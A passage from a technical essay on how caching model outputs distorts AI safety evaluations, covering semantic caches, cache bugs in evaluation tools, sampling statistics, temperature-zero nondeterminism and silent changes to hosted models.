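SafeCache uses similarity only to find a candidate. It then extracts the conditions under which the stored answer was acceptable, compares them with the new request, and has a language model check doubtful cases. At its strictest setting, it made no errors on the refusal pairs. But its extraction rules cover only five kinds of condition, and almost half of the pairs were invalid by design, so the percentages don't predict error rates in ordinary traffic. The figures for vCache suggest that most of the safe savings came from prompts that were almost identical.

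Even a perfect result on this test would not make the method suitable for evaluations. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) defines a valid hit as one whose stored answer is correct and complete for the new request, but an evaluator needs the answer the target model would actually have given, mistakes included. If the model would have written the phishing email for the supposed fraud trainer, a stored refusal might be acceptable to a help desk, but it would hide the failure the evaluation was meant to detect.

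The same difference affects how to read the results in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026). Shah tested systems that look up documents before answering, and measured the share of all queries that received a wrong stored answer. With a plain semantic cache and questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, the share was 22% for paraphrased questions, 35% when the underlying documents had changed, and 51.5% in multi-turn conversations. It was 15.5% even when users repeated a question word for word. Reuse can't have introduced the errors on repeated questions. They are included because the measure counts any stored answer that disagrees with the reference, even one that was wrong when the model first gave it. An evaluator studying that model would treat those 15.5% as correct hits.

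The Shah test closest to a change of wording in a safety evaluation used questions that looked like earlier ones but drew on different documents. The plain cache answered 62% of them from storage, yet the reported share of wrong answers was zero. That is hard to believe for questions chosen to need different evidence, and the scoring may have missed errors. Shah's own method, which checks stored answers against freshly retrieved documents, brought wrong answers down to zero in every HotpotQA test, but it did so by reusing stored answers for at most about 6% of queries.

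Some products include a semantic cache, so an evaluator may use one without having chosen it. Cloudflare's *Control AI Search similarity cache freshness* (2026) announced that its search service would keep answers for 48 hours by default instead of a fixed 30 days, and would let customers clear them. The cache belongs in a test of what users of such a product see, but an evaluator who wants to test the model itself has to turn it off or bypass it.

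### Bugs in evaluation caches

According to Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation*, the evaluation library stores answers under the model's name, a hash of the model's configuration and the task name. An evaluator could change a task's settings, keep its name and compare new answers with old ones from a different version of the test. The developers' note on the fix, *MMLU Redux and Fixing the caching (#883)*, says they added a hash of the task's configuration "to make sure we actually compare generations from the same task version".

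Until 28 October 2026, Inspect had a bug that affected caches set never to expire. It could read that setting back from a log as one week, and some sets of evaluations also ran with the one-week limit. An evaluator who had stored a set of answers so that two rubrics could be compared on it would have got new answers on the eighth day.

Another fault affected the request itself. Inspect can reuse a file it has already uploaded to Google. Until early October, it did so whenever the contents matched, even if the evaluator had declared a different file type, so the model could receive a document labelled as the wrong type. The fix added the file type and the user's account to the key for reusing uploads.

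The most troublesome bug affected models that evaluators run themselves through Hugging Face's software. When several requests arrived at once, Inspect could process all of them with the first request's model and settings. An evaluator comparing temperature 0 with temperature 1 might have got both sets of answers at temperature 0. With caching on, Inspect would have stored one of those sets under keys for temperature 1, because the keys recorded the settings the evaluator had asked for. UK AISI fixed this on 6 October 2026, but upgrading doesn't repair entries already on disk. Unless they have expired, the evaluator has to delete them with `inspect cache clear`.

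## One stored answer and the range of answers a model gives

A cache hit can match the request exactly and still return only one of the answers the model might have given. Whether stored answers are a representative sample depends on how many separate calls to the model produced them.

### What a failure rate estimates

Suppose an evaluation has N prompts. Each prompt has a failure probability p, the chance that the judge would label a fresh answer to it as a failure. (A judge can give different verdicts on the same text, but assume for now that it doesn't.) The model's true failure rate is the average of p over the prompts. Nobody can observe p directly, so the evaluator collects K answers to each prompt and reports the share that failed.

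This share differs from the true rate partly because the model answers the same prompt in different ways, and partly because some prompts are riskier than others and the evaluator has only some of the prompts that could have been used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set and splits the variance into these two parts. In simplified notation:

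variance of the measured rate = (B + W/K) / N

B is the variance of p between prompts. W is the variation within prompts, the average of p × (1 − p). A prompt that always fails or never fails adds nothing to W, and one that fails half the time adds the most. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured rate.

If the K results for each question are copies of one cache entry, the variance is (B + W) / N, the same as for a single answer. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, which makes W twice as large as B. Collecting two separately generated answers per question then cuts the variance by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half.

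Sometimes the evaluator cares only about the N prompts in the test, perhaps because a regulator has specified them. B then drops out, and the variance is W/(NK) with fresh answers and W/N with copies.

### Five answers and five copies

If an evaluation collects five results for each of 200 prompts, and every prompt fails 5% of the time, then B is zero because the prompts are equally risky, and W is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With five fresh answers per prompt, the standard error is the square root of 0.0475/1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points. With five copies of one stored answer per prompt, it is the square root of 0.0475/200, or about 1.5 points. Software that treats the 1,000 results as independent gives 0.7 points in both cases. If the measured rate is 5%, the evaluator would report a 95% range of 3.6% to 6.4% for the copied data, which support only a range of 2% to 8%.

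Real prompts vary in risk. In the next table, the average failure rate stays at 5%, but the way failures are spread over the 200 prompts changes. The entries are standard errors in percentage points.

| Failure pattern | New prompts: five fresh answers | New prompts: five copies | These 200 prompts: five fresh answers | These 200 prompts: five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 5% of the time | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
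| 20 prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 prompts always fail, the rest never | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Copies do the most harm when the model's behaviour on many prompts varies from run to run, and none when its behaviour on each prompt is fixed. Software that pools all 1,000 results would report 0.7 in every row, which can be too low or too high even when every answer is fresh. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors for 16 models run five times on each of 99 programming problems. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for claims about new problems and about twice the correct width for claims about those 99.

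For claims about new prompts, Miller recommends averaging the results for each prompt first and calculating the standard error from those averages. This also protects against copies that the evaluator doesn't know about. The average of five copies is always 0 or 1, so the 200 averages are more spread out than they would be with five separately generated answers per prompt, and the standard error is 1.5. The evaluator still loses precision, but the reported standard error reflects that loss.

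Related prompts cause a milder version of the same problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Because the prompts were reused, those responses were equivalent to only about 1,716 independent ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared two ways of choosing 100 maths problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.2 when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. An evaluator who caches answers to ten rewordings of one harmful request therefore has less evidence than ten independent answers would provide, even if every answer is different.

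Inspect's epoch number normally keeps copied answers out of the results, but a cache key without a sample number allows them. Merging two logs can also introduce copies. If the December run took all its answers from November's cache, the merged file has ten results per prompt but only five separately generated answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that caching by a provider would break their assumption of independent runs, and that they had no check for it. An evaluator can look for copies by searching for answers that match word for word. Short stock refusals often match by chance, but two long answers generated at a normal temperature almost never do.

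How many fresh answers are worth generating depends on B and W. In Zhou and colleagues' data, models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%. Two or three runs were enough to estimate how the variance divides between B and W. These figures come from programming problems at a temperature of 0.3, and W would probably be larger at the higher temperatures that many evaluations use.

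### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time. The chance of at least one failure in 25 fresh answers is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. If the 25 results are copies of one answer, the chance is 2%.

Copies don't bias the average failure rate, so this problem is easy to miss. With 200 such prompts and 25 results each, the expected rate is 2% either way. Fresh answers would show at least one failure on about 79 of the prompts, while copies would show 25 failures out of 25 on about four prompts and none on the rest. A developer who saw the copied results might correct the failures on those four prompts and believe the model was fixed.

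A result with no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an evaluator needs 299 independent trials to keep the chance of missing a 1% failure rate below 5%. Sixty prompts with five copies of a stored answer each produce 300 results but only 60 independent trials, which would miss a 1% failure rate about 55% of the time.

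People who misuse a model can send the same prompt again. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each across four temperatures. For 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one answer complied fully. Among those combinations, the median expected number of attempts to get full compliance was two. This median leaves out most of the rarest failures, because a model that fully complies with a prompt 2% of the time has only a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once in 20 answers.

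For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, Larsen found that one answer got the same label as the majority of five answers 90.3% of the time. But a majority label hides the failures that matter in a safety evaluation. If the model complies with a prompt twice and refuses three times, the majority label is refusal, and a single stored refusal counts as correct.

Single answers can also mislead someone who is comparing prompts. Suppose the evaluator words the bank-email request in two ways, and the model complies with each 30% of the time. With one stored answer to each wording, there is a 42% chance that one is a refusal and the other a usable email. The evaluator may then think the wording caused a difference that came from chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this mistake to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in experimental psychology,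 in which researchers treat a random sample as if it were a fixed quantity.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee one answer

A model's answers to the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token and should in theory give the same answer every time. One stored answer therefore may not represent them all.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces most of the variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can therefore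 produce slightly different token probabilities at a busy moment than at a quiet one. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then depends on that token.

The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version of this method took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

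LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running open-weight models. Over 50 trials, each test produced a single output in deterministic mode, compared with up to 18 different outputs in normal operation. Someone who runs the target model on their own hardware can use such a mode, and a stored temperature-zero answer is then as good as a new call with the same setup. With a hosted model, the provider decides whether to use such a mode.

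Later measurements show that the variation differs between models. According to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave different outputs at temperature zero about a quarter of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so less than a tenth of the time. Larsen compared five temperature-zero answers to each harmful prompt. All five were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and for 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

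Most of these differences didn't affect the verdict. More than 80% of Qwen's prompts produced different texts, but the label changed on only 9.2%, and some of those changes came from the judge. For Llama the label changed on 5.1%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) offers a likely explanation: this kind of numerical variation barely affects tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that is almost certain to refuse a prompt will therefore refuse it on a busy server too. The label is at risk of changing on prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and a safety evaluator has most reason to sample those repeatedly.

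Many current models don't let users set the temperature to zero. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept a temperature setting either, according to a table a user posted on OpenAI's forum in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, though some do when reasoning is off.

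Where the temperature can be set, lowering it changes what the evaluator measures, and Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise. Each of the 200 prompts gets a harmful answer 5% of the time at the normal temperature. If the model's most likely response to every prompt is a refusal, all 200 will probably pass at temperature zero. The evaluator would then report a failure rate of 0%, with no sampling error, when the rate at the normal temperature is 5%.

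### Comparing judges on the same answers

Re-scoring stored answers isolates the effect of a new rubric and makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the evaluator has one stored answer to each of 200 prompts. Under the old rubric, 16 of them fail (8%). Under a stricter rubric, the same 16 fail and so do six more, for a total of 22 (11%). The difference on these answers is exactly six verdicts, with no sampling error, and the evaluator can read all six answers.

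The difference between the rubrics on other answers is still somewhat uncertain. The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Verdicts on the same texts mostly agree, so the covariance is large, and the standard error of the three-point difference is 1.2 percentage points. If the evaluator had collected 200 new answers for the stricter rubric, and the prompts were all about equally risky, the standard error would have been 2.9 points, too large to distinguish the difference from chance.

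For this situation, Mitra's framework includes McNemar's test, which uses only the answers on which the two sets of verdicts disagree. If the rubrics were equally strict, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance of all six going the same way would be about 3%. Copies would invalidate this test too. With five copies of every answer, the six disagreements would become 30, and the calculated chance would fall to about one in 500 million, although the evaluator had learned nothing new.

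Pairing also helps when comparing two target models, because the same prompts are usually hard for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how large a difference between typical models must be to reach statistical significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Treating the two scores as separate samples requires a gap of about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to eight, and averaging many answers to each problem as well lowers it to between two and four.

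Wang found repeated sampling very useful, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that it helped little, mainly because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues looked at a single model's score, where much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, and repeats can't reduce it. Wang looked at paired comparisons, where most of that uncertainty cancels out and the rest comes largely from the randomness of the answers. Cached copies of an answer are therefore especially harmful when an evaluator compares two similar models, because the evaluator expects repeats to reduce the noise and copies don't. Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, so the size of the gain in safety evaluations is still unknown.

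### Tuning a scorer to the stored set

Testing rubrics on the same stored answers makes them easy to compare, but it also makes it easy to fit a rubric too closely to those answers. Suppose people have labelled the 200 stored answers, and the evaluator revises the rubric after reading each batch of the judge's mistakes. Several of the harmful emails happen to end with "for training purposes only", so the evaluator adds a line telling the judge to treat that phrase as a sign of compliance. Agreement with the human labels goes up. But in new answers the phrase may be rare or appear mostly in harmless examples, so the added line may do nothing or cause new errors.

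Measured agreement can rise even if none of the revisions helps. Suppose ten versions of a rubric would each agree with people on 90% of answers in the long run. On a set of 200 answers, each version's measured agreement has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best of the ten would score about 93% on average, by luck. Versions of one rubric usually share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but the evaluator who picks the winner will still tend to overestimate its agreement with people. Running the winner again on the same stored answers can't reveal the overestimate.

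The remedy is to test the final rubric on answers that were not used to choose it. The evaluator can set some stored answers aside before tuning starts. All the answers to one prompt should go on the same side of the split. They tend to resemble each other, so testing on one answer after tuning on the others could overstate how well the rubric works on new prompts. If the rubric will score the current target model, new answers from that model are a better test, because they also show whether its style has changed since the stored answers were generated. People have to label the new answers too, which adds to the cost of the model calls.

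A random sample of 200 fresh answers would measure overall agreement to within about four percentage points. But if the failure rate is 5%, only about ten of the answers will be harmful, too few to tell whether the judge misses a tenth of harmful answers or a third. The evaluator can find more harmful answers by collecting extra answers to prompts that have failed before, as long as the extras are not counted in the overall failure rate. If the evaluator reads the judge's mistakes on the held-out set and revises the rubric again, those answers become part of the tuning set, and the next version needs new ones.

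## How a hosted model changes while its name stays the same

Collecting more answers to each prompt tells us more about the model that wrote them, but it can't show that the endpoint still serves the same model. The user of a hosted model sees a name, a reply and some metadata, and the provider can change almost everything that produces the reply without changing the name.

### The layers behind an endpoint

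*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the provider doesn't disclose. The provider can change the model's weights or the software and instructions around it. A chatbot can also behave differently from an API that offers a model of the same name. The table lists these layers separately and shows which ones a snapshot identifier fixes, based on what providers promise and what researchers have observed.

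| Layer | Example of a change | Does a snapshot identifier fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version behind the name | An alias starts to point to a newer model | Yes |
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | Yes, on the provider's word |
| Numerical precision | The provider stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory | Unclear |
| Hidden system prompt | The provider adds an instruction to every conversation | Unclear |
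| Reasoning settings | The model starts to reason less at "low" effort | Not reliably |
| Safety filters and routing | A stricter classifier blocks more requests or sends them to another model | No |
| Serving software and hardware | The provider moves the model to different chips | No |

For a safety evaluation, filters are probably the most important layer that the model identifier doesn't specify. When an endpoint refuses to write the bank email, the refusal may come from the target model or from a classifier that stopped the request. If the provider later loosens the classifier, the stored refusal no longer describes how the service behaves. Filters can also differ between companies that offer the same model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks.

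Precision varies between companies too. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, says it serves `gpt-oss-120b` in a four-bit format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose. An evaluator who switches between them can't tell how much of any difference in the results comes from rounding.

### What providers promise, and why they change things

Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID", according to documentation quoted in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026). "Configuration" could cover a hidden system prompt or the numerical precision, so the table marks both "unclear". But Anthropic reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each token, and expects these changes to cause only "minor differences". OpenAI goes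 further, presenting snapshots on its model pages as a way to keep a model's behaviour consistent, as well as its version.

Providers promise much less about aliases. Anthropic warns that its aliases "update over time", and Google says that an auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. Groq automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. An evaluator who caches answers under such a name has no guarantee that the model behind it will stay the same.

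Providers have good reasons to change a service without changing its name. A provider that learns of a new way around its safety filter has to fix the filter for every customer, including those who pinned a snapshot a year ago. Freezing everything would also mean keeping old chips and software running for each snapshot. And many customers want improvements without editing their code. DeepSeek said it kept old model names for backward compatibility while it upgraded the models behind them.

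These reasons justify changing the service, but not doing so silently. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log any change to a component such as the system prompt, a classifier or a routing rule, and disclose it within a fixed period. A large shift in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts would require a full new evaluation. A notice that a filter has changed needn't explain how, so it would give attackers little help, and evaluators would know which stored results to check.

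### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known early study of this problem, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. On sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 21% in March to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. An evaluator who reused the March results in June would have reported about four times GPT-4's June rate and a quarter of GPT-3.5's.

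More attention went to the finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes this as a fall "without any version change", but the study that measured it compared two dated versions. Software that called plain `gpt-4` would have moved from one to the other, while software that named the March version would have kept using it as long as OpenAI offered it.

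Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that many readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. The June version often wrapped its code in formatting marks, which the test counted as a failure without checking whether the code was correct. Another task asked whether a number was prime, and all the numbers in the original test were prime. GPT-4 went from nearly always answering "prime" in March to nearly always answering "not prime" in June, so its score fell sharply, although it may have been no better at the task in March.

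The objection is right, and how much it matters to a safety evaluator depends on the claim the stored result supports. A failure rate measures behaviour, so a fall from 21% to 5% on sensitive questions is a real change in what users could get, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 had lost the ability to answer. If the claim is about what a model could do for a determined attacker, a later rise in refusals is a weak reason to lower the estimate.

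### Redirected names and misrouted requests

A model name that includes a date can still be redirected to a different model. In May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and pointed the previous preview's name, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, at it. Google told developers they didn't need to do anything to get the improved model. An evaluator who published a failure rate in June using answers cached in April would have been describing a model that Google had already replaced.

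Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` alias in 19 months, about one every two months. A cache entry kept for six months would have fallen three releases behind on average. DeepSeek recorded these changes publicly, so an evaluator who read the release notes could have discarded the old entries in time.

Some changes are accidental, and the provider may not tell users about them until it has found the cause. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem on three faults that had degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. Chishti and colleagues note that a routing error affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and that another fault inserted stray characters into the output. The misrouted requests went to servers set up for longer inputs. Anthropic also said that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or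 server load.

Suppose the model normally fails on 8% of harmful requests and failed on 20% of those sent to the wrong servers. (Both numbers are invented, since the postmortem was about quality rather than safety.) At the worst point, the overall rate would have been 0.84 × 8% + 0.16 × 20%, or 9.9%. An evaluator using stored answers from July would have reported 8% throughout and missed the fault. An evaluator who filled the cache at the worst point would have kept reporting 9.9% after Anthropic repaired the routing.

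### Pinned snapshots in 2026

When a provider moves an alias or misroutes a request, a different model or server answers. Several studies from 2026 also found changes in behaviour when, as far as outsiders could tell, the snapshot was the same.

Huang used 1.35 million calls to study how ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google respond to moral dilemmas. The study compared 768 matched trials from June and August for Claude Sonnet 4.6, called under an identifier that Anthropic promises to keep fixed. At low effort, the model decides whether to reason before it answers. It reasoned on 59% of repeats in June and on none in August. Requesting maximum effort brought back about 80% of the earlier volume of reasoning, but this didn't restore the June setup because the model then reasoned on every repeat.

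Over the same period, the model began to refuse two dilemmas about vets. Huang found no notice of either change. With reasoning switched off, the model's bias linked to the order of the printed options roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while its bias linked to the wording of yes-or-no questions stayed at −0.273. An evaluator who re-checked only the second bias would have concluded that nothing had changed.

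The halved bias is the weakest part of this evidence, because it rests on 11 matched groups of questions. The requests in the two rounds also differed slightly, because Huang sent them through a command-line program that adds its own text to each prompt, including a date and a version stamp. A date stamp might slightly change a small bias, but it is unlikely to make a model stop reasoning altogether. When Huang sent identical prompts to two other Claude models two to four weeks apart, the answers matched 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, which suggests that a Claude model's answers change little when the service is stable.

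Reusing cached safety results from June would have hidden both changes. An August evaluation would have scored June's answers, when the model reasoned more than half the time, even though it had since stopped reasoning entirely. If reasoning helps the model recognise harmful requests, its true failure rate would have risen while the reported rate stayed the same. The cache would also have returned June's answers to the dilemmas that the model refused in August.

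OpenAI's snapshots show a similar problem. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had given the same prompt to the same snapshot in 2024.

| When | Calls | Answered "yes" | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
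| Second half of 2024 (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 1,000 | 41.5% | 1.7% |
| 5 March 2026 | 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.7% |
| 14 March 2026 | 100 | 14% | 21% |

The API returned the same version name on both days in March. If the underlying rate of "yes" had been constant, a gap as wide as that between 30.3% and 14% would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The rise in refusals over those nine days could more easily be chance. The comparison with 2024 also depends on how closely Himmelreich matched the earlier study's way of sorting answers. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or serving software, but didn't record the field in each reply that identifies the backend configuration and so can't show it.

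Himmelreich noticed the drop only because the second round included the original prompt again, alongside three new wordings. One of these reversed the options from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" and got 14%, the same as the original, so the fresh results show no effect of order. A cache would have returned the original prompt's answers from 5 March, while the reversed prompt went to the model. The comparison would then have been 30% against 14%, and reversing the options would have appeared to roughly halve the rate.

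When a hosted model has changed under the same name, a partly filled cache is riskier than a full one. A full cache at least gives a consistent record of the earlier period. With a partly filled cache, only the new prompts reach the model, so the software compares answers from two periods and reports any difference as an effect of the prompt.

Some researchers already check for such changes when they reuse old outputs. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures how models respond when a user disputes their answers. For each model, a little over a fifth of the data on moral questions came from compatible records of earlier rounds. When the researchers sent identical requests again, they found that one result for Gemini 3.5 Flash had shifted by 29 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 45), so they collected that model's data again. Without this check, they would have reported the shift as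 a property of the model.

### Published safety scores and the API

A safety score in a developer's system card is also a stored result, and evaluators often quote one instead of running the test. To rely on it, they need to know that the model tested is the one they can call. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can verify this for nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They scored each provider on up to 29 questions, using only public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access.

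| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that users can pin | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety report that names a snapshot users can call | 1, in part |
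| A way to trace an API reply to the report on that model | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives detailed safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. An evaluator who calls the dated snapshot and finds a higher failure rate can't tell whether the model has become less safe or whether OpenAI tested something else.

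Anthropic came closest to evaluating the same model it released. It stated that it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, which users can call by name. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. These scores are useful as an upper limit on what the model can do, but readers shouldn't expect a new run on the released model to reproduce them.

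The zero in the last row means that the public has no way to verify the link. It isn't evidence that any provider tested one model and sold another. Even an exact identifier in a safety report would not meet the standard, because the name in an API reply is itself the provider's claim, and outsiders can't inspect the weights, system prompt or filters behind it. One researcher scored all nine providers, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each score.

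Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and later call an identical copy, which a model name alone does not guarantee. If a developer that keeps its weights secret published a hash, outsiders still could not inspect the model, but the developer would be committed to one version.

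Evaluators can't always re-run a test independently. Six of the nine providers' terms of service restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage it. Providers also retire models, though another host may keep a model available for longer. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. An evaluator could have repeated an old test on Bedrock during those 143 days, but Bedrock's filters and serving software may differ from those of the service that produced the stored answers.

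### Three levels of identity

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) began with a different project, which required a model that would judge partial solutions to arithmetic problems consistently. Zhu and Zhang set their standards for consistency in advance. In one test, they sent 100 requests, each asking the model to rank ten candidates, and sent byte-identical requests at least 24 hours later. The metadata in the replies was also identical, but only 78 of the rankings were unchanged, fewer than the 99 their plan required.

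What they first called overnight drift was re-run variation. They tested this by sending the same requests five times a day on two days. Rankings from the same day agreed 80.5% of the time, and rankings from different days agreed 80.0%. Over five further days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. Matching a full ranking of ten is a demanding test because one swap between neighbours counts as a failure. The top choice stayed the same in 95 of the original 100 requests.

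Some reports of drift rest on weaker evidence. Chishti and colleagues describe a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suggest that Anthropic silently changed its infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, through a web interface, so variation between runs explains the result just as well. Himmelreich's data are better evidence of a change, because the rates were stable within each session but differed between sessions.

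From their results, Zhu and Zhang derive three levels of identity that researchers should report alongside settings such as temperature.

| Level | What the evaluator can identify | What a stored result supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model name | The endpoint's behaviour during the test |
| L1 | A snapshot that the provider pins | The same weights, on the provider's word, but not the same behaviour |
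| L2 | Self-hosted weights with a recorded hash, on known hardware and software in deterministic mode | Nearly the same behaviour, if the evaluator has checked it under realistic load |

Most careful evaluators work at L1, and they could also record the backend identifier, `system_fingerprint`, as Himmelreich recommends. But Zhu and Zhang found that it is a poor guide to whether answers will repeat. For Mistral and Qwen models it was blank. For OpenAI it took 19 values in one day's tests, and pairs of rankings with the same value agreed slightly less often (85.4%) than pairs with different values (88.4%). For DeepSeek it stayed constant, yet the rankings agreed only 87.9% of the time. Recording the identifier is easy and may help someone investigate a large change afterwards. But an evaluator who discarded cached answers whenever it changed would have discarded OpenAI's many times in a day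 for no benefit.

L2 rules out most of the changes in this section, because nobody can replace the weights or add a filter without the evaluator's knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers. Zhu and Zhang ran their 100 requests on their own copy of an open-weight model, using the kind of deterministic mode that gave Thinking Machines 1,000 identical answers. Well-formed rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle. With eight other streams of requests running, they agreed 89.3% of the time, about the same as on the shared endpoints. Zhu and Zhang tested one model on one setup and didn't record the graphics driver version, so the fault may be specific to that setup. An evaluator who relies on deterministic mode should therefore test it with the server busy before treating a stored answer as equal to a new one.

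## Testing whether a hosted model has changed

An evaluator who can't inspect a hosted model can still compare its current answers with its cached ones. This comparison is a *two-sample test*, which is used to decide whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the problem as a hypothesis test. Let P be the distribution of the model's answers at the earlier date, meaning the probability of every possible answer to each prompt, and let Q be the distribution today. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are the same. The evaluator samples from both and rejects the hypothesis if the samples differ by more than chance would explain. At a significance level of 5%, the test reports a change at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a real change.

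Stored generations can serve as the sample from P if they came from separate calls with the same prompts and settings. Five copies of one answer would vary much less than five fresh answers, which could cause the test to detect a change when there was none. The new calls also have to bypass every cache, or the test will compare the stored answers with themselves.

### Why matching strings doesn't work

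Repeating a stored request at temperature zero and checking whether the text is the same is an unreliable test, because an unchanged model's output can also vary between runs. Even when the model has changed, a mismatch is little evidence about safety. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with lower-precision 8-bit copies, giving them harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Only 8%, 35% and 7% of the copies' replies matched the originals token for token, and the judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. But the labels changed in both directions, so the overall rates of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, all within the range of chance.

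Matching also fails at temperature 1, because long answers almost never repeat. The old and new samples will share no strings whether or not the model has changed.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return more than text. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a provider can return the logarithms of the highest ones, called *log probabilities* or logprobs. A probability of 0.5, for example, has a natural logarithm of −0.69. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, but around a stable average. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on that average:

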